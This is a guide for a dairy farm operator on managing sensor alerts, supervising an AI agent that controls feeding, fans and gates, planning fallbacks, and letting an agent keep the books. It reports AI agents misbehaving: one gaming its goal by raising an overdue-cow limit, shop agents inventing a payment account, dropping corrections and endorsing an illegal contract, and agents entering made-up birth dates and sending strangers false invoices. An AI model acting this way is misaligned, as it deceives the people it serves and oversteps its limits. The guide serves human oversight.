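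The operator of the example farm can base the number of alerts on the time she has to check them. Bavarian farmers spent a median of ten minutes a day checking udders in the barn, on top of the five minutes with the lists. If she can spare 20 minutes a day and each check takes five, she can check four cows a day. That limit has to cover every system that sends alerts, because a robot, a collar and a feeder that each flag four cows will give her twelve to check.

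If the list is over budget for a week, she should raise a threshold or switch off a type of alert that she never acts on. Otherwise she will get used to skimming the list and start to ignore it. If the list stays under budget, she can lower a threshold to catch more disease. Emergencies do not count toward the budget. A cow she had no time for today should be at the top of tomorrow's list.

Official advice can be stricter. German guidance for robot farms recommends checking the warning lists and the herd at least twice a day and examining every flagged cow immediately. In the EU, visibly abnormal milk may not go into the tank, even if the cow could wait a few days for treatment. Before raising a threshold, the operator should therefore agree with her vet and dairy on how to check the milk. Many of the Bavarian farmers also looked for flakes and clots on the robot's milk filter. This takes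 little time and can reveal a case the sensors missed, though the farmer still has to find out which cow is affected.

Penn State Extension also advises farms to decide who will respond to each kind of alert and what that person will do. If a farm has one full-time operator, she is the obvious person to respond, except when she is on holiday. Deciding what she will do is more useful because it helps her identify unnecessary alerts. If she cannot say how she would respond to an alert, she probably does not need it.

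### Ranking and thresholds

The two warning levels already give a rough ranking. On the example farm, the higher level flags 2.5 cows, of which 31% are sick, and the lower level adds 5.7 cows, of which 13% are sick. An operator who can check four cows will find about a third more sick ones by starting with the higher-level warnings than by choosing flagged cows at random.

Urgency also matters, because some problems get much worse within an hour and others barely change in a week. The operator could sort her alerts like this:

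| How the alert reaches her | Examples | When she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call, day or night | The robot has stopped; a calving is making no progress; the fans have failed on a hot night; a cow has stopped visiting the robot and stopped eating | At once |
| Morning and evening list | A strong mastitis warning; a recently calved cow is eating much less; a cow is overdue for milking | The same day |
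| Weekly list | A cow has high cell counts but normal milk; a collar's battery is low | Within the week |
| No alert | A change in lying time alone; anything that leads to no action | No action |

Disease is most common around calving, so a sensor's alert is more likely to be true if the cow has recently calved. Suppose 10% of cows in their first month after calving have mastitis, compared with 2% of those late in lactation. At the lower warning level, 39% of alerts would be true in the first group and 10% in the second.

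The operator could therefore use the lower level for recently calved cows and the higher one for the rest. If six cows are in their first month, her list would average about three cows, one of them sick. With the higher level alone, it would average 2.5 cows, 0.8 of them sick. She would find nearly a quarter more sick cows for roughly two extra checks every three days. This assumes that the sensor is equally accurate in both groups, which may be wrong because the conductivity of milk also changes over a lactation. She can use her own tally to check whether the two levels work. If the robot's software allows only one threshold, an agent that can read the data could apply both.

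Default settings may also be wrong for a particular farm. Penn State Extension describes health alerts designed on smaller European herds with access to the outdoors. On a farm with 1,200 cows in indoor stalls, the same alerts would flag too many healthy animals, because recently calved cows there live next to the parlour and walk less. A small farm that grazes its cows could have the opposite problem with a system designed for large indoor herds.

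A threshold can also miss a slow decline. The Kentucky system compared each cow with her own previous ten days. If a cow eats 3% less every day, she will be eating 31% less after 12 days, but her recent average falls too. She is never more than about 16% below it, so the 30% alert doesn't go off. An agent could add a weekly comparison with the month before, or with other cows at the same stage. The ten-day average is also unreliable for a cow that calved three days ago, because it includes the calving and doesn't show what is normal for her.

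### Night calls and the sound of silence

Night alarms are among the worst sources of stress for robot owners, so the operator should allow a call only if she would get up and do something that could not wait until morning. A list of possible mastitis cases does not justify a call. Even under the strict standard for severe mastitis, which produces 475 false alerts a year, alerts would wake her about three nights a week for two severe cases a year.

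Requiring a second sign can prevent most false night calls. Suppose the system rings only if the cow has also eaten far less than usual, which happens by chance to 5% of healthy cows. False night calls then fall from about 158 a year to eight, provided the two signs are unrelated in healthy cows. However, some sick cows will show only one sign and have to wait until the morning list. With two severe cases a year, many operators would accept that risk, but others would rather take the extra calls during the weeks when most of their cows are calving.

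Urgent calls should come from one number that the phone lets through when it is on silent. Everything else can arrive without a sound. If the weekly list also makes the phone buzz at two in the morning, the farmer will eventually switch the phone off and miss the call about a calving.

No alerts can mean that the herd is healthy or that the system has failed. Lee, Tedeschi and Seo (2026), in *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production*, list missing data, drifting sensors, loose attachments and communication failures among the barriers to using sensors on farms. Several of these problems result in a screen with no alerts, just as a healthy herd does.

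The operator therefore needs a regular signal that the system is working. For example, a message at six each morning could report that sensors on 63 of the 65 cows have sent data in the last 12 hours, name the two cows whose sensors have not, and give the time of the robot's last milking. A "system OK" message is less useful, because a program can keep sending it after the sensors have stopped.

People easily overlook a message that fails to arrive, so an outside monitoring service should check that the farm's system is still online. The system can contact the service every 15 minutes, and the service phones the operator if an hour passes without contact. The service has to run separately from the agent and the farm's internet connection, or one failure will stop both the alerts and the warning that they have stopped.

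She can also test the system from collar to alert by taking a collar off a cow and hanging it on a nail. The system should report within a day or so that the cow has stopped eating. If a list that normally has eight cows on it has been empty for two days, a broken sensor is a more likely explanation than a sudden absence of mastitis.

### Letting an agent filter the alerts

An agent could do much of this sorting. It can combine three alerts about the same cow into one entry, add that she calved six days ago, and put her at the top of the list. If 20 cows eat less on the same morning, it can send one message suggesting that the operator check the feed. This would probably help, since the Kentucky farmers responded better to shorter lists and to changes in several behaviours at once.

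Evidence is mixed on whether software can pick out false alerts. *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches* describes statistical models that reduced false alerts, including one that tracked milk yield and conductivity over time. In *Discriminating between true-positive and false-positive clinical mastitis alerts from automatic milking systems*, Steeneveld, van der Gaag and colleagues (2010) tried to separate true from false alerts using additional information about the cow. According to Bausewein and colleagues, data from outside the robot did not help. But in the Bavarian field test, monthly cell counts helped identify the cows that tended to trigger false alerts.

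Using that clue as a filter is dangerous. A cow with a persistently high cell count is more likely to set off a false alert, but she is also at risk of clinical mastitis. An agent that dropped her from the list would make the same mistake as farmers who stop checking chronic cows. The agent could make it more consistently, because a farmer who walks past the cow may still notice that she looks unwell.

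The operator also cannot tell from a filtered list how many sick cows are missing from it. Suppose an agent on the example farm removes 80% of the false alerts and wrongly removes 10% of the true ones. The list shrinks from eight cows to fewer than three, and half of them are sick. A worse agent that removes the same share of false alerts but 30% of the true ones would produce a list of nearly the same length, with 44% of the cows sick. Both lists look far better than the original, in which only 19% of the cows were sick. But the first agent's list contains 55% of all the sick cows in the herd and the second's only 43%, compared with 61% before filtering.

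An agent that learns from the operator's responses could make this worse. If she dismisses alerts on Sundays because she is with her family, the agent may learn that Sunday alerts do not matter. If she never checks cow 17, which is old and lame, the agent may stop sending alerts about that cow. The operator should therefore give a reason when she dismisses an alert, even if the only choices are "checked, healthy" and "no time", and the agent should learn only from alerts marked "checked, healthy".

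Of the 151 sensor systems that Sani and colleagues reviewed, 91% stopped at interpreting sensor data, and none recommended or carried out an action for the farmer. Commercial products not described in journals may do more, but a buyer has no published evidence on how many sick cows an agent that filters alerts will fail to report.

Until such evidence exists, the agent should sort alerts without deleting them. In its morning message, the agent could report that it received eight alerts, put three cows on the list and held back five, with the number of each held-back cow and a short reason. A held-back cow should go on the list if her alert repeats or her readings get worse. The operator can look at a few of the held-back cows from time to time to test the agent's judgement.

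Alerts that justify a phone call should bypass the agent. The robot already rings the farmer when it breaks down, and the fans and the calves' milk feeder can have simple alarms of their own. If these calls had to pass through the agent, it could block them by crashing or misjudging them. The agent may also call the farmer itself, for example when it sees a difficult calving on camera, but it should not be able to cancel a machine's call or raise the threshold that triggers it.

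## Supervising an agent that acts on animals

An agent that sorts alerts badly can delay treatment for a sick cow, but one that controls the feeder, the gates or the fans can also make a healthy cow ill. None of the sensor systems reviewed by Sani and colleagues acted on a cow, so most of the evidence on such agents has to come from milking robots and from accidents in barns with automatic ventilation, usually pig barns. The accidents are a good guide to how fast harm can happen, because pigs suffocate just as quickly whether a storm or an agent has stopped the fans. They cannot show how often agents would make such mistakes, and newspapers rarely report fan failures in which the back-up worked.

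### How each action can cause harm

The times in this table are rough guides and depend on the weather, the building and the age of the animals.

| What the agent controls | How harm arises | How soon it shows | What a person can see without a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Too much concentrate, too little feed, or none | Hours in young calves, a day or two in cows | Empty trough, hollow left flank, loose dung, few cows chewing the cud |
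| Milking permission | The robot turns away cows that need milking or admits cows that don't | Half a day to a day | Tight udders, milk dripping in the stalls, a queue at the robot |
| Separation | A gate shuts a cow away from feed, water or the robot | Hours | A cow calling at the gate, a dry trough in the pen |
| Climate | Fans stop or air inlets close | Minutes in a closed barn, hours in an open one | Fast breathing, animals crowding near openings, stale air |
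| Virtual fencing | The boundary moves across the animals or cuts them off from water | Minutes for electric pulses, hours for thirst | Animals bunched together, startled or outside the field |
| Treatment advice | The cow gets the wrong treatment, or the right one too late | A day or more | A cow that is no better the next morning |

Feeding errors are easy to make because how much a cow eats of one feed affects how much she eats of another. On most farms with milking robots, cows eat concentrate in the robot and a mixed ration at the trough. Goldsmith's *Encouraging Voluntary Visits in Automatic Milking Systems* cites research in which cows ate 0.5 to 1.5 pounds less of the mixed ration for every extra pound of concentrate. An agent that gives a thin cow another kilogram of concentrate might raise her total intake by half a kilogram or lower it by as much. The extra concentrate also adds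 starch to her diet, which can upset her stomach. If the agent cuts the concentrate to save money, cows have less reason to visit the robot. Feed costs fall at once, but the missed milkings may take days to appear.

A robot milks a cow only if its software allows it, usually because enough hours have passed since her last milking or she should have enough milk. An agent told to increase production might allow more frequent milking. On the example farm, milking each of 65 cows 2.5 times a day, at seven minutes per milking, would keep the robot busy for 19 hours. Three milkings each would take nearly 23 hours and leave little time for cleaning or faults. Low-ranking cows would suffer, since *Robotic milking and cattle welfare* (Cutress) reports that they can wait longer to get in. The average number of milkings might look excellent even if the same few young cows were last in the queue every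 morning.

Separation gates send a cow into a side pen after milking so that the farmer can treat or inseminate her. The danger is that everybody forgets her. An agent should separate a cow only if the pen has water and feed and someone has agreed to come by a certain time. If nobody comes by then, the agent should ring the operator.

The example farm's agent may turn the fans up without asking, but it should not be able to turn them below a minimum, which the operator can set in the fan controller itself. She can check the result by watching a resting cow's flank and counting its breaths for half a minute. More than about 30 breaths means the cow is probably too hot.

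A virtual fence is a boundary on a map. Each animal wears a collar that tracks its position by satellite, plays a warning sound as it nears the line, and gives it an electric pulse if it keeps going. Most cattle learn to turn back at the sound. They can learn this only if the line is predictable, and an agent that moves it several times a day to make better use of the grass may make it unpredictable. If the agent moves the line past resting cows, they will be outside the fence without having moved. The operator should ask the vendor whether an animal outside the line can walk back without a pulse, how many pulses the collar gives before it stops, and what happens when the battery or the phone signal fails.

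She should also draw an outer boundary that the agent cannot change and make sure every area it may choose has a water trough. She still needs an ordinary fence along a road or railway, because a collar can't physically stop a frightened cow. During the daily visit, she can look for sores under the collars and for good grass that the animals avoid. Some countries restrict collars that give electric pulses, so she should check the law before buying any.

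Treatment advice does harm more slowly, and the operator may mistake the harm for bad luck. Among the studies of metabolic disorders in the review by Sani and colleagues, only one reported both sensitivity and specificity, at 71% and 47%. The system it tested flagged more than half of the healthy cows. If an agent recommended treatment for every flagged cow, the operator would dose healthy animals. The agent can help more by listing what to check on the cow and showing the farm vet's written instructions for the suspected illness.

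### What sensors notice first and what people notice first

The case for constant sensing is strong. Lee and colleagues point out that behaviour often changes before a person can see any illness. A collar measures that behaviour all night. Goldsmith cites research in which cows with mastitis changed how often they went to the milking robot up to a week before anyone diagnosed them. Cutress describes a study of more than 200 robot owners, in which 80% found it easier to detect illness than with their old milking system and 66% had changed how they managed the herd's health. These are the opinions of people who had bought the robots, but they are consistent with the measurements.

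Milking robots don't seem to distress cows much either. Cutress found little evidence that cows were more stressed by a robot than by a milking parlour once they had got used to it, except in some barns where one-way gates force cows through the robot to reach their feed.

But the sensors measure only certain things. Milking robots do not detect udder wounds or the skin disease that can form in the udder's folds, according to Bausewein and colleagues, and Cutress notes that the robots are poor at recognising dirty teats. Lee and colleagues report that ear tags that measured cud-chewing well indoors gave variable results at pasture. A person with a torch would find a wound in seconds, but would be much less likely to notice that a cow had chewed the cud for an hour less than usual.

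The two sources of information are therefore most useful if the operator collects them separately. None of this evidence shows that an agent makes good decisions once it has detected a change. For example, an agent may detect from a collar that a cow is eating less and respond by giving her more of the concentrate that upset her stomach.

### The daily round

The operator should walk past all the animals before she opens the agent's list of possibly sick cows, and then compare the list with what she saw. If she reads it first and it names three cows, she will look for those three and may miss a fourth that is standing with her head down. Nobody has tested on farms which order finds more sick cows, but walking first takes no extra work and lets her form an opinion before the software influences it.

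A good time to check the herd is just after fresh feed arrives, because healthy cows get up to eat and a cow that stays behind is easy to spot. The operator first checks the air, water and feed, since a problem with any of these could harm the whole herd. Then she looks for any cow that is alone, lame, breathing fast or hollow in the left flank, which sinks when a cow has eaten little. She checks the side pen for cows that the gates have shut in, looks at the queue by the robot, and finishes with the calves. In 15 minutes she can give each of the 65 cows about 14 seconds. She writes down the numbers of the cows that worry her before she goes to the screen.

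If a cow is in the operator's notes and on the list, she examines that cow first. If a cow is only on the list, she checks it again, since the sensors may have caught something early. A cow that is only in her notes needs attention just as much, and also helps her judge the system. Three lame cows in a month that never reached the list would suggest that the system is not much use for detecting lameness on this farm.

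Last, she reads what the agent changed overnight and checks it against what she saw. If the agent cut the ration because cows were leaving feed, she should have seen feed left in the trough. She responds to any alarm call before doing any of this.

In the Bavarian survey, 34% of farmers checked the herd in the barn for udder problems once a day or less, although German guidance recommends twice. A round every morning and a shorter one in the evening would also halve the longest time a silent failure could go unseen.

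### Why missing data is a warning

A cow too ill to walk to the robot drops out of the udder-health data, but she should appear on the list of overdue cows. Farmers call these fetch cows because somebody has to bring them to the robot. Goldsmith cites a study in which farms fetched about 4% of the herd per robot each day, or roughly three cows, though other surveys found up to 25%. On a Tennessee farm, 80% of the herd was on the list at least once in seven months, but only 5% on any given day.

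Most fetch cows are not seriously ill. Some have recently calved and are still learning to use the robot, and others are timid or not hungry. In one study, however, lame cows were 2.2 times as likely to need fetching as cows that weren't lame. If 13 of the example farm's 65 cows were lame, about 35% of the cows on the fetch list would be lame, compared with 20% of the herd. Mastitis and other illnesses also put cows on the list.

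Fetching an overdue cow can hide the problem that made her late. If a hurried relief worker pushes her into the robot, the software counts her as milked and removes her from the list. Goldsmith advises inspecting these cows for illness or injury. The best time is before the cow moves, because the operator can then see how she gets up and walks. A cow that is overdue two days running needs a proper examination, even if she was milked both times.

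An agent can also hide overdue cows. If its goal is to reduce the time spent fetching them, the quickest way is to raise the limit for counting a cow as overdue from 12 hours to 16. This shortens the list, but a sick cow waits four hours longer to be fetched. The operator should therefore set the limit herself and keep the agent from changing it.

An average can also mislead when an animal is missing from the data. Suppose 64 cows give 28 litres each and a sick one gives 10, so the herd averages 27.7 litres. The next day the sick cow cannot get to the milking robot. If the agent averages only the cows that were milked, the figure rises to 28.0 and the herd seems to have improved. A daily message should therefore start with a count, such as "65 cows expected, 64 milked, cow 23 missing since 4 p.m. yesterday." If the agent fills a gap with an estimate or yesterday's reading, it should always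 mark the substitution.

### What the law already requires

European law dealt with part of this problem long before AI agents existed. *Council Directive 98/58/EC of 20 July 1998 concerning the protection of animals* (1998) sets minimum standards that EU countries must write into their own laws. Animals whose welfare depends on frequent human attention "shall be inspected at least once a day". The same minimum applies to any automatic or mechanical equipment that the animals need to stay healthy. The farmer must repair any defect immediately or, if that is impossible, protect the animals in some other way.

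If the animals depend on artificial ventilation, the farm must have a back-up that guarantees enough fresh air, and "an alarm system must be provided to give warning of breakdown". Somebody must test the alarm regularly. This rule would normally cover a closed calf shed with fans, but it may not cover a cow barn with open sides, because the cows can still breathe when the fans stop.

The Directive's annex does not mention software or make clear whether a camera can carry out the daily inspection. An operator would be unwise to rely on one. Separate EU rules on calves require the owner or the person responsible for the animals to inspect housed calves twice a day. A milking robot or a calf feeder is clearly essential equipment. If an agent controls it, a sensible daily inspection includes the settings the agent has chosen, because a feeder that works properly can still deliver the wrong ration.

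The annex also requires farmers to record medicines and deaths and to keep these records for three years. An inspector can ask for them at any time, including after the vendor has closed or the computer has failed.

England is no longer bound by EU law but has kept these rules and made some of them stricter. Under *Schedule 1 General conditions under which farmed animals must be kept*, the ventilation alarm must work even when its main electricity supply has failed. The farmer must test the alarm and thoroughly inspect the back-up at least once every seven days. While equipment is broken, the farmer must protect the animals, including by feeding and watering them in other ways. Farmers elsewhere could sensibly adopt the weekly test, since a rule to test "regularly" can easily lead to testing only once a year.

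The EU has been slow to reform its rules. The Brussels Times' *End of Cage Age* reports that a citizens' initiative with 1.4 million signatures, End the Cage Age, called for a revision of the Directive itself. The European Commission promised a ban on cages but missed its own 2023 deadline. On 25 November 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have published a new timeline. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the ruling does not oblige the Commission to propose the ban.

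Ralchev's (2026) slides for a meeting of the World Organisation for Animal Health give December 2026 as the expected date for the first proposal. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), the Commission is expected to present it on 9 December, and a leaked draft would phase out cages for laying hens and end the routine killing of male chicks. The draft may still change. For now, dairy farmers should plan around the 1998 wording on inspection and equipment.

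### When ventilation fails

One accident shows why the law requires a back-up as well as an alarm. In July 2019, about 2,100 pigs suffocated in a barn in Maarheeze, in the south of the Netherlands, when a power cut stopped the air supply during a record heatwave. DutchNews (2019) reported that the alarm on the farmer's phone worked and he went to the barn immediately, but many of the pigs were already dead.

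At a pig unit in Nordhausen, Germany, 2,460 pigs died after the ventilation broke down. The alarm apparently did not work, according to *Around 2,500 pigs die in Nordhausen*, a statement by the German Animal Welfare Federation, which campaigns against such barns. In a case in Australia, an alarm reached a security company, but the company could not reach the staff on call. Employees came to work and found a shed full of dead pigs, according to The Daily Advertiser's *baked to death*.

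Back-ups fail too, sometimes for the same reason as the main system. CBC's *Thousands of pigs die after April storm knocked out power* describes a barn in Manitoba, Canada, where both the back-up generators and the phone alerts failed in a storm that had also closed the roads. Power cuts in the area lasted from around ten in the evening until noon the next day, and about 2,000 pigs died. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, records a smaller case in France in which a thunderstorm cut the power, an opening that should have automatically let in air malfunctioned, and 234 pigs died.

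These were mostly large, closed barns, and cows in an open-sided barn would be in much less danger. But an agent can cause a failure that many alarms would miss. If it sets the fans to zero, an alarm that detects power cuts stays silent because the electricity is still on. The alarm should therefore measure the air, for example with a thermometer at animal height, and call the operator without going through the agent.

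### The Swiss cyberattack

In November 2023, Vital Bircher, a Swiss farmer with more than 70 cows, found that the computer connected to his milking robot had stopped receiving data. Criminals had encrypted the farm's records and wanted about $10,000 to unlock them. NC State Extension's *Milk Cow dies in Data Hostage Case* explains that the attack hit the computer and that the cows could still be milked. The title of Security Affairs' August 2024 report, *Crooks took control of a cow milking robot*, overstates what happened.

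Bircher did not pay. Specialists recovered the older records, but the recent insemination dates were gone, so he no longer knew which cows were pregnant or for how long. One cow kept lying in the same stall. A vet found that her calf had died inside her, and she could not be saved either. The incident cost Bircher about 6,000 Swiss francs, including the vet and a new computer.

He believes he lost the cow because the date was missing. That is plausible, though the calf might have died anyway and nobody can check. Losing a list of dates to theft can do harm even when every machine works. After the attack, Bircher began copying his records to an external drive every week and unplugging it afterwards, so an attacker could not reach the copy.

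The example farm could do the same and also print a single sheet listing the calving dates for the next eight weeks, the cows under treatment and the day each one's milk may go back into the tank. If each of the 65 cows calves about once a year, the sheet needs only ten calving dates. NC State Extension also recommends testing that the back-up can be restored, keeping farm machines on a separate network from the household's computers, and writing support numbers on paper. The separate network matters more when the farm uses an agent, because someone who takes over the agent can use every login it has.

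### Planning the fallback by time to harm

A fallback is the way the work gets done when the system is down. The operator should plan for the fastest harm first. For each system, she adds up the time an alarm takes to reach her and the time she needs to get there and fix the problem. If the total is longer than the animals can safely wait, the fallback has to start without her.

| What has stopped | Time to harm | Fallback on the example farm |
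|---|---|---|
| Ventilation in a closed calf shed | Minutes | Shutters that fall open when the power fails; an alarm with its own battery; a generator |
| Fans in the open cow barn on a hot day | One to a few hours | Open every door and curtain; generator |
| Virtual fence | Minutes to hours | Ordinary fence along the road; bring the animals in |
| Water | A few hours in heat | Generator for the pump; a tank from a neighbour |
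| Calves' milk feeder | One missed feed | Bottles, buckets and a written recipe for the milk |
| Milking robot | About half a day | Generator; the dealer's emergency line; a neighbour with a parlour |
| Herd records | Days | The printed sheet and the unplugged drive |
| The agent itself | None, if the machines return to the operator's settings | Do its work by hand |

The operator should review these times with her vet and adjust them to her own buildings. A monitoring service that calls after an hour without a signal is fast enough for the milking robot but far too slow for a closed shed.

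If each cow in milk drinks 100 litres on a warm day, a herd of 65 needs 6,500 litres, which is too much to carry in buckets. In a power cut as long as the one in Manitoba, the robot would miss 76 to 114 milkings, and every cow would miss at least one. One person cannot milk 65 cows by hand, so the only realistic option for most single-robot farms is a generator that can run the robot and its compressor. Arranging help with a neighbour is still worthwhile, but the same storm may have cut the neighbour's power.

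If the internet fails and everything else still works, most of the barn's equipment should keep running, but it may also keep following the agent's last instruction. The operator should choose machines that end temporary changes automatically, because she may not notice for hours that the connection is down.

### One page for the relief worker

The relief worker needs instructions that she can follow with no screen and no signal. The example farm's page hangs by the barn door:

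1. Walk past all the cows and calves before you look at the computer. Check air, water and feed. Write down any animal that is alone, lame, breathing fast or not eating.
2. Count the cows. There should be 65.
3. Now open the list. Look at each overdue cow before you fetch her.
4. Cows with a red leg band have had medicine. Their milk must not go into the tank. Check the printed sheet, even if the computer disagrees.
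5. The agent may turn the fans up and change the feed slightly. If it asks you to approve anything, say no and ring me.
6. If the agent does something odd, unplug the box marked AGENT. The machines will go back to my settings. You can't do any harm by unplugging it, and I won't mind.
7. If the power fails, open the calf shed first. Then start the generator, then ring me.
8. If the robot stops and you can't restart it in 15 minutes, ring the dealer, then me.
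9. Ring the vet at once if a cow can't get up, a calving makes no progress for an hour, or a calf refuses two feeds.

The phone numbers for the operator, the neighbour, the vet, the robot dealer and the electrician go at the bottom. The sixth line is true only if the operator has tested it. It may be the most useful line, because a relief worker who is afraid of breaking expensive equipment will hesitate to unplug it.

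### A drill for the example farm

The operator can test the whole plan in an hour on a mild weekday morning. She asks the robot dealer beforehand how to cut the power safely and makes sure no cow is in the robot when she does. The relief worker works from the page alone, and the operator follows her and says nothing unless an animal or a person is at risk.

The farmers first unplug the agent and check that the feeder, fans and gates return to the operator's settings. Next they unplug the router and check whether the robot keeps milking and whether an urgent alarm still reaches the phone. Then they switch off the power to the barn and record how long it takes for the phone to ring, for the calf shed to be opened and for the generator to get the fans turning again. Afterwards they restore everything and check that the machines' clocks are right and that no cow is missing from the lists.

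Suppose the phone rings after three minutes and the generator takes ten to start. If the operator had been in her farthest field, 20 minutes away, the fans would have been off for 33 minutes. If the vet thinks the calves could be in danger after 30 minutes on a hot day, the plan is too slow even when every part of it works. Shutters that open when the power fails would be a better solution than hurrying, because one day she will be further away and the shutters would give the calves air within seconds. The next drill should include them.

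Four drills a year and a five-minute alarm test each week would take a little over eight hours, worth about €210 at €25 an hour. If the relief worker has to ask a question during the drill, something is missing from the page, and the operator can add the answer the same day.

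## Supervising an agent that keeps the books and pays bills

An unfed cow shows signs of it within a day or two, but a wrong payment can go unnoticed until the accountant prepares the year-end accounts. A farmer who lets an agent handle money therefore needs a routine for finding such errors.

The evidence comes from experiments in which agents ran shops and cafés, and from tests in which AI models did the accounts of mostly invented companies. None of it involved a farm. A dairy farm usually sells its milk to one buyer at a price it does not set, so an agent has little chance to sell the milk too cheaply. But the farm buys feed, fuel and services much as a shop buys stock, so an agent would probably make similar mistakes in buying and record-keeping there.

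### Money tasks and their typical errors

| Task | Typical error | Where the operator can see it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting transactions | It files a repair as a new machine, or a private purchase as a farm cost | The original invoice | File without asking |
| Paying invoices | It pays twice, pays a forger, or pays for goods that never came | Bank statement, delivery notes, feed bin | Prepare the payment, then ask |
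| Subsidy and tax forms | It enters the wrong field or an old herd count, or invents an answer for a compulsory box | Field map, herd register, last year's form | Draft only |
| Loan applications | It leaves out a debt or makes a hopeful forecast | Loan statements, the last three years' accounts | Draft only |
| Price protection | It gets the quantity wrong, or buys when it should sell | The broker's confirmation, if she can read it | Nothing |

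The operator sends the forms and loan applications herself because she is responsible for what they state.

Price protection is off limits to the agent on the example farm because the operator could not recognise a mistake. In half a year, 65 cows giving 28 litres a day produce about 332,000 litres. To protect that milk against a fall in price, the farm has to sell futures contracts. If the price then drops by 3 cents a litre, the farm loses about €10,000 on the milk and gains about as much on the contracts. If the agent had bought contracts, the farm would lose about €10,000 on the milk and as much again on the contracts. An operator who has never traded futures could easily think the trade was right whether the confirmation showed a purchase or a sale.

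### An agent in charge of a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is the fullest public account of an agent running a small business. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the fridge.

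The shop lost money. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

It also failed to learn from correction. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A farmer who corrects her agent in conversation should check a week later whether the correction has lasted. If the correction is important, she should add it to the agent's written instructions or, better, set a limit at the bank that enforces it.

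The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that newer Claude models largely eliminated loss-making weeks, although the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Anthropic counted mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. The agent had to check both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Its stock list now always showed what it had paid for each item, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering. It could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to confirm every purchase. Anthropic made these changes along with the change of model, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed, but a farmer can copy the procedures cheaply. For example, a farmer could require the agent to show the last price paid beside every new feed invoice.

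Anthropic added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, to manage the first, but it did not help much. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the whole price of the sale each time. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of its manager. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so a farmer who has a second agent approve the first one's payments may gain very little.

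Neither agent saw a problem when a product engineer proposed a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager called the idea brilliant. It found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and chose $0.65 for 400 pounds, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the market price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference in cash, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

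Another employee then pointed out that this was illegal. The Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. The manager cancelled the deal and apologised.

At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed only $60, so no sensible spending limit would have stopped the contract. The agents had researched the price but ignored the law, and the shop avoided trouble because someone in a large office happened to know the law on onions. A farmer working alone can't count on a colleague to catch such a mistake. She can instead forbid the agent from making certain kinds of agreement until her accountant or lawyer has read them, including any that fix a future price, guarantee someone else's debt or run for more than a few months.

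### Trials with newer models

Stronger models have removed some of these faults. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year in the vending business, in which some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the goods. Its leaderboard shows GPT-6 Astra turning $500 into an average of $15,515. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports his view that the agent in a newer shop keeps better track of its cash than earlier agents, which kept buying when they were nearly bankrupt. But that agent wrongly told a reporter that the shop sold tea.

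Agents have done worse running real businesses than simulated ones. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that used Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported a month later that Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs said this happened because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and older orders had dropped out of what Mona could see.

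Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases and that the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. A lack of customers is less of a problem for a dairy farm than for a café, but forgotten orders are a problem for both, so a farm's agent should have to check open orders and current stock before it buys anything.

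The newest models also lost money. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses of $18 to $503 for all 15. The businesses ran for only 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*), and most people would also lose money in the first three days of a business. How the agents filled in forms is more relevant to a farm. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates to sign up for services, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. An agent that invents a birth date to get past a compulsory box could also invent a field's area on a subsidy form.

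Agents can also send false bills. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which agents running on seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. It had reached its email limit and found that the payment company would still deliver invoices. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices. A farmer could receive such an invoice even if no criminal was involved, and her own agent might pay it.

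### How small bookkeeping errors build up

Suppose the example farm has 60 transactions a month and its agent files 98% of them correctly. About 14 entries a year would then be wrong, though most would do little harm on their own.

Repeated mistakes are worse than single ones. If the agent records January's €400 service bill for the milking robot as a machine purchase, it may copy that entry in February. If this continues, by December €4,800 of servicing is missing from the year's costs and the farm's profit looks too high, so the farm may pay too much tax. Each entry looks right because it matches the one before. Other errors are hard to notice because they cancel out. If the agent leaves out one €300 invoice and enters another €300 invoice twice, the total is correct, but the farm owes one supplier money and has overpaid the other.

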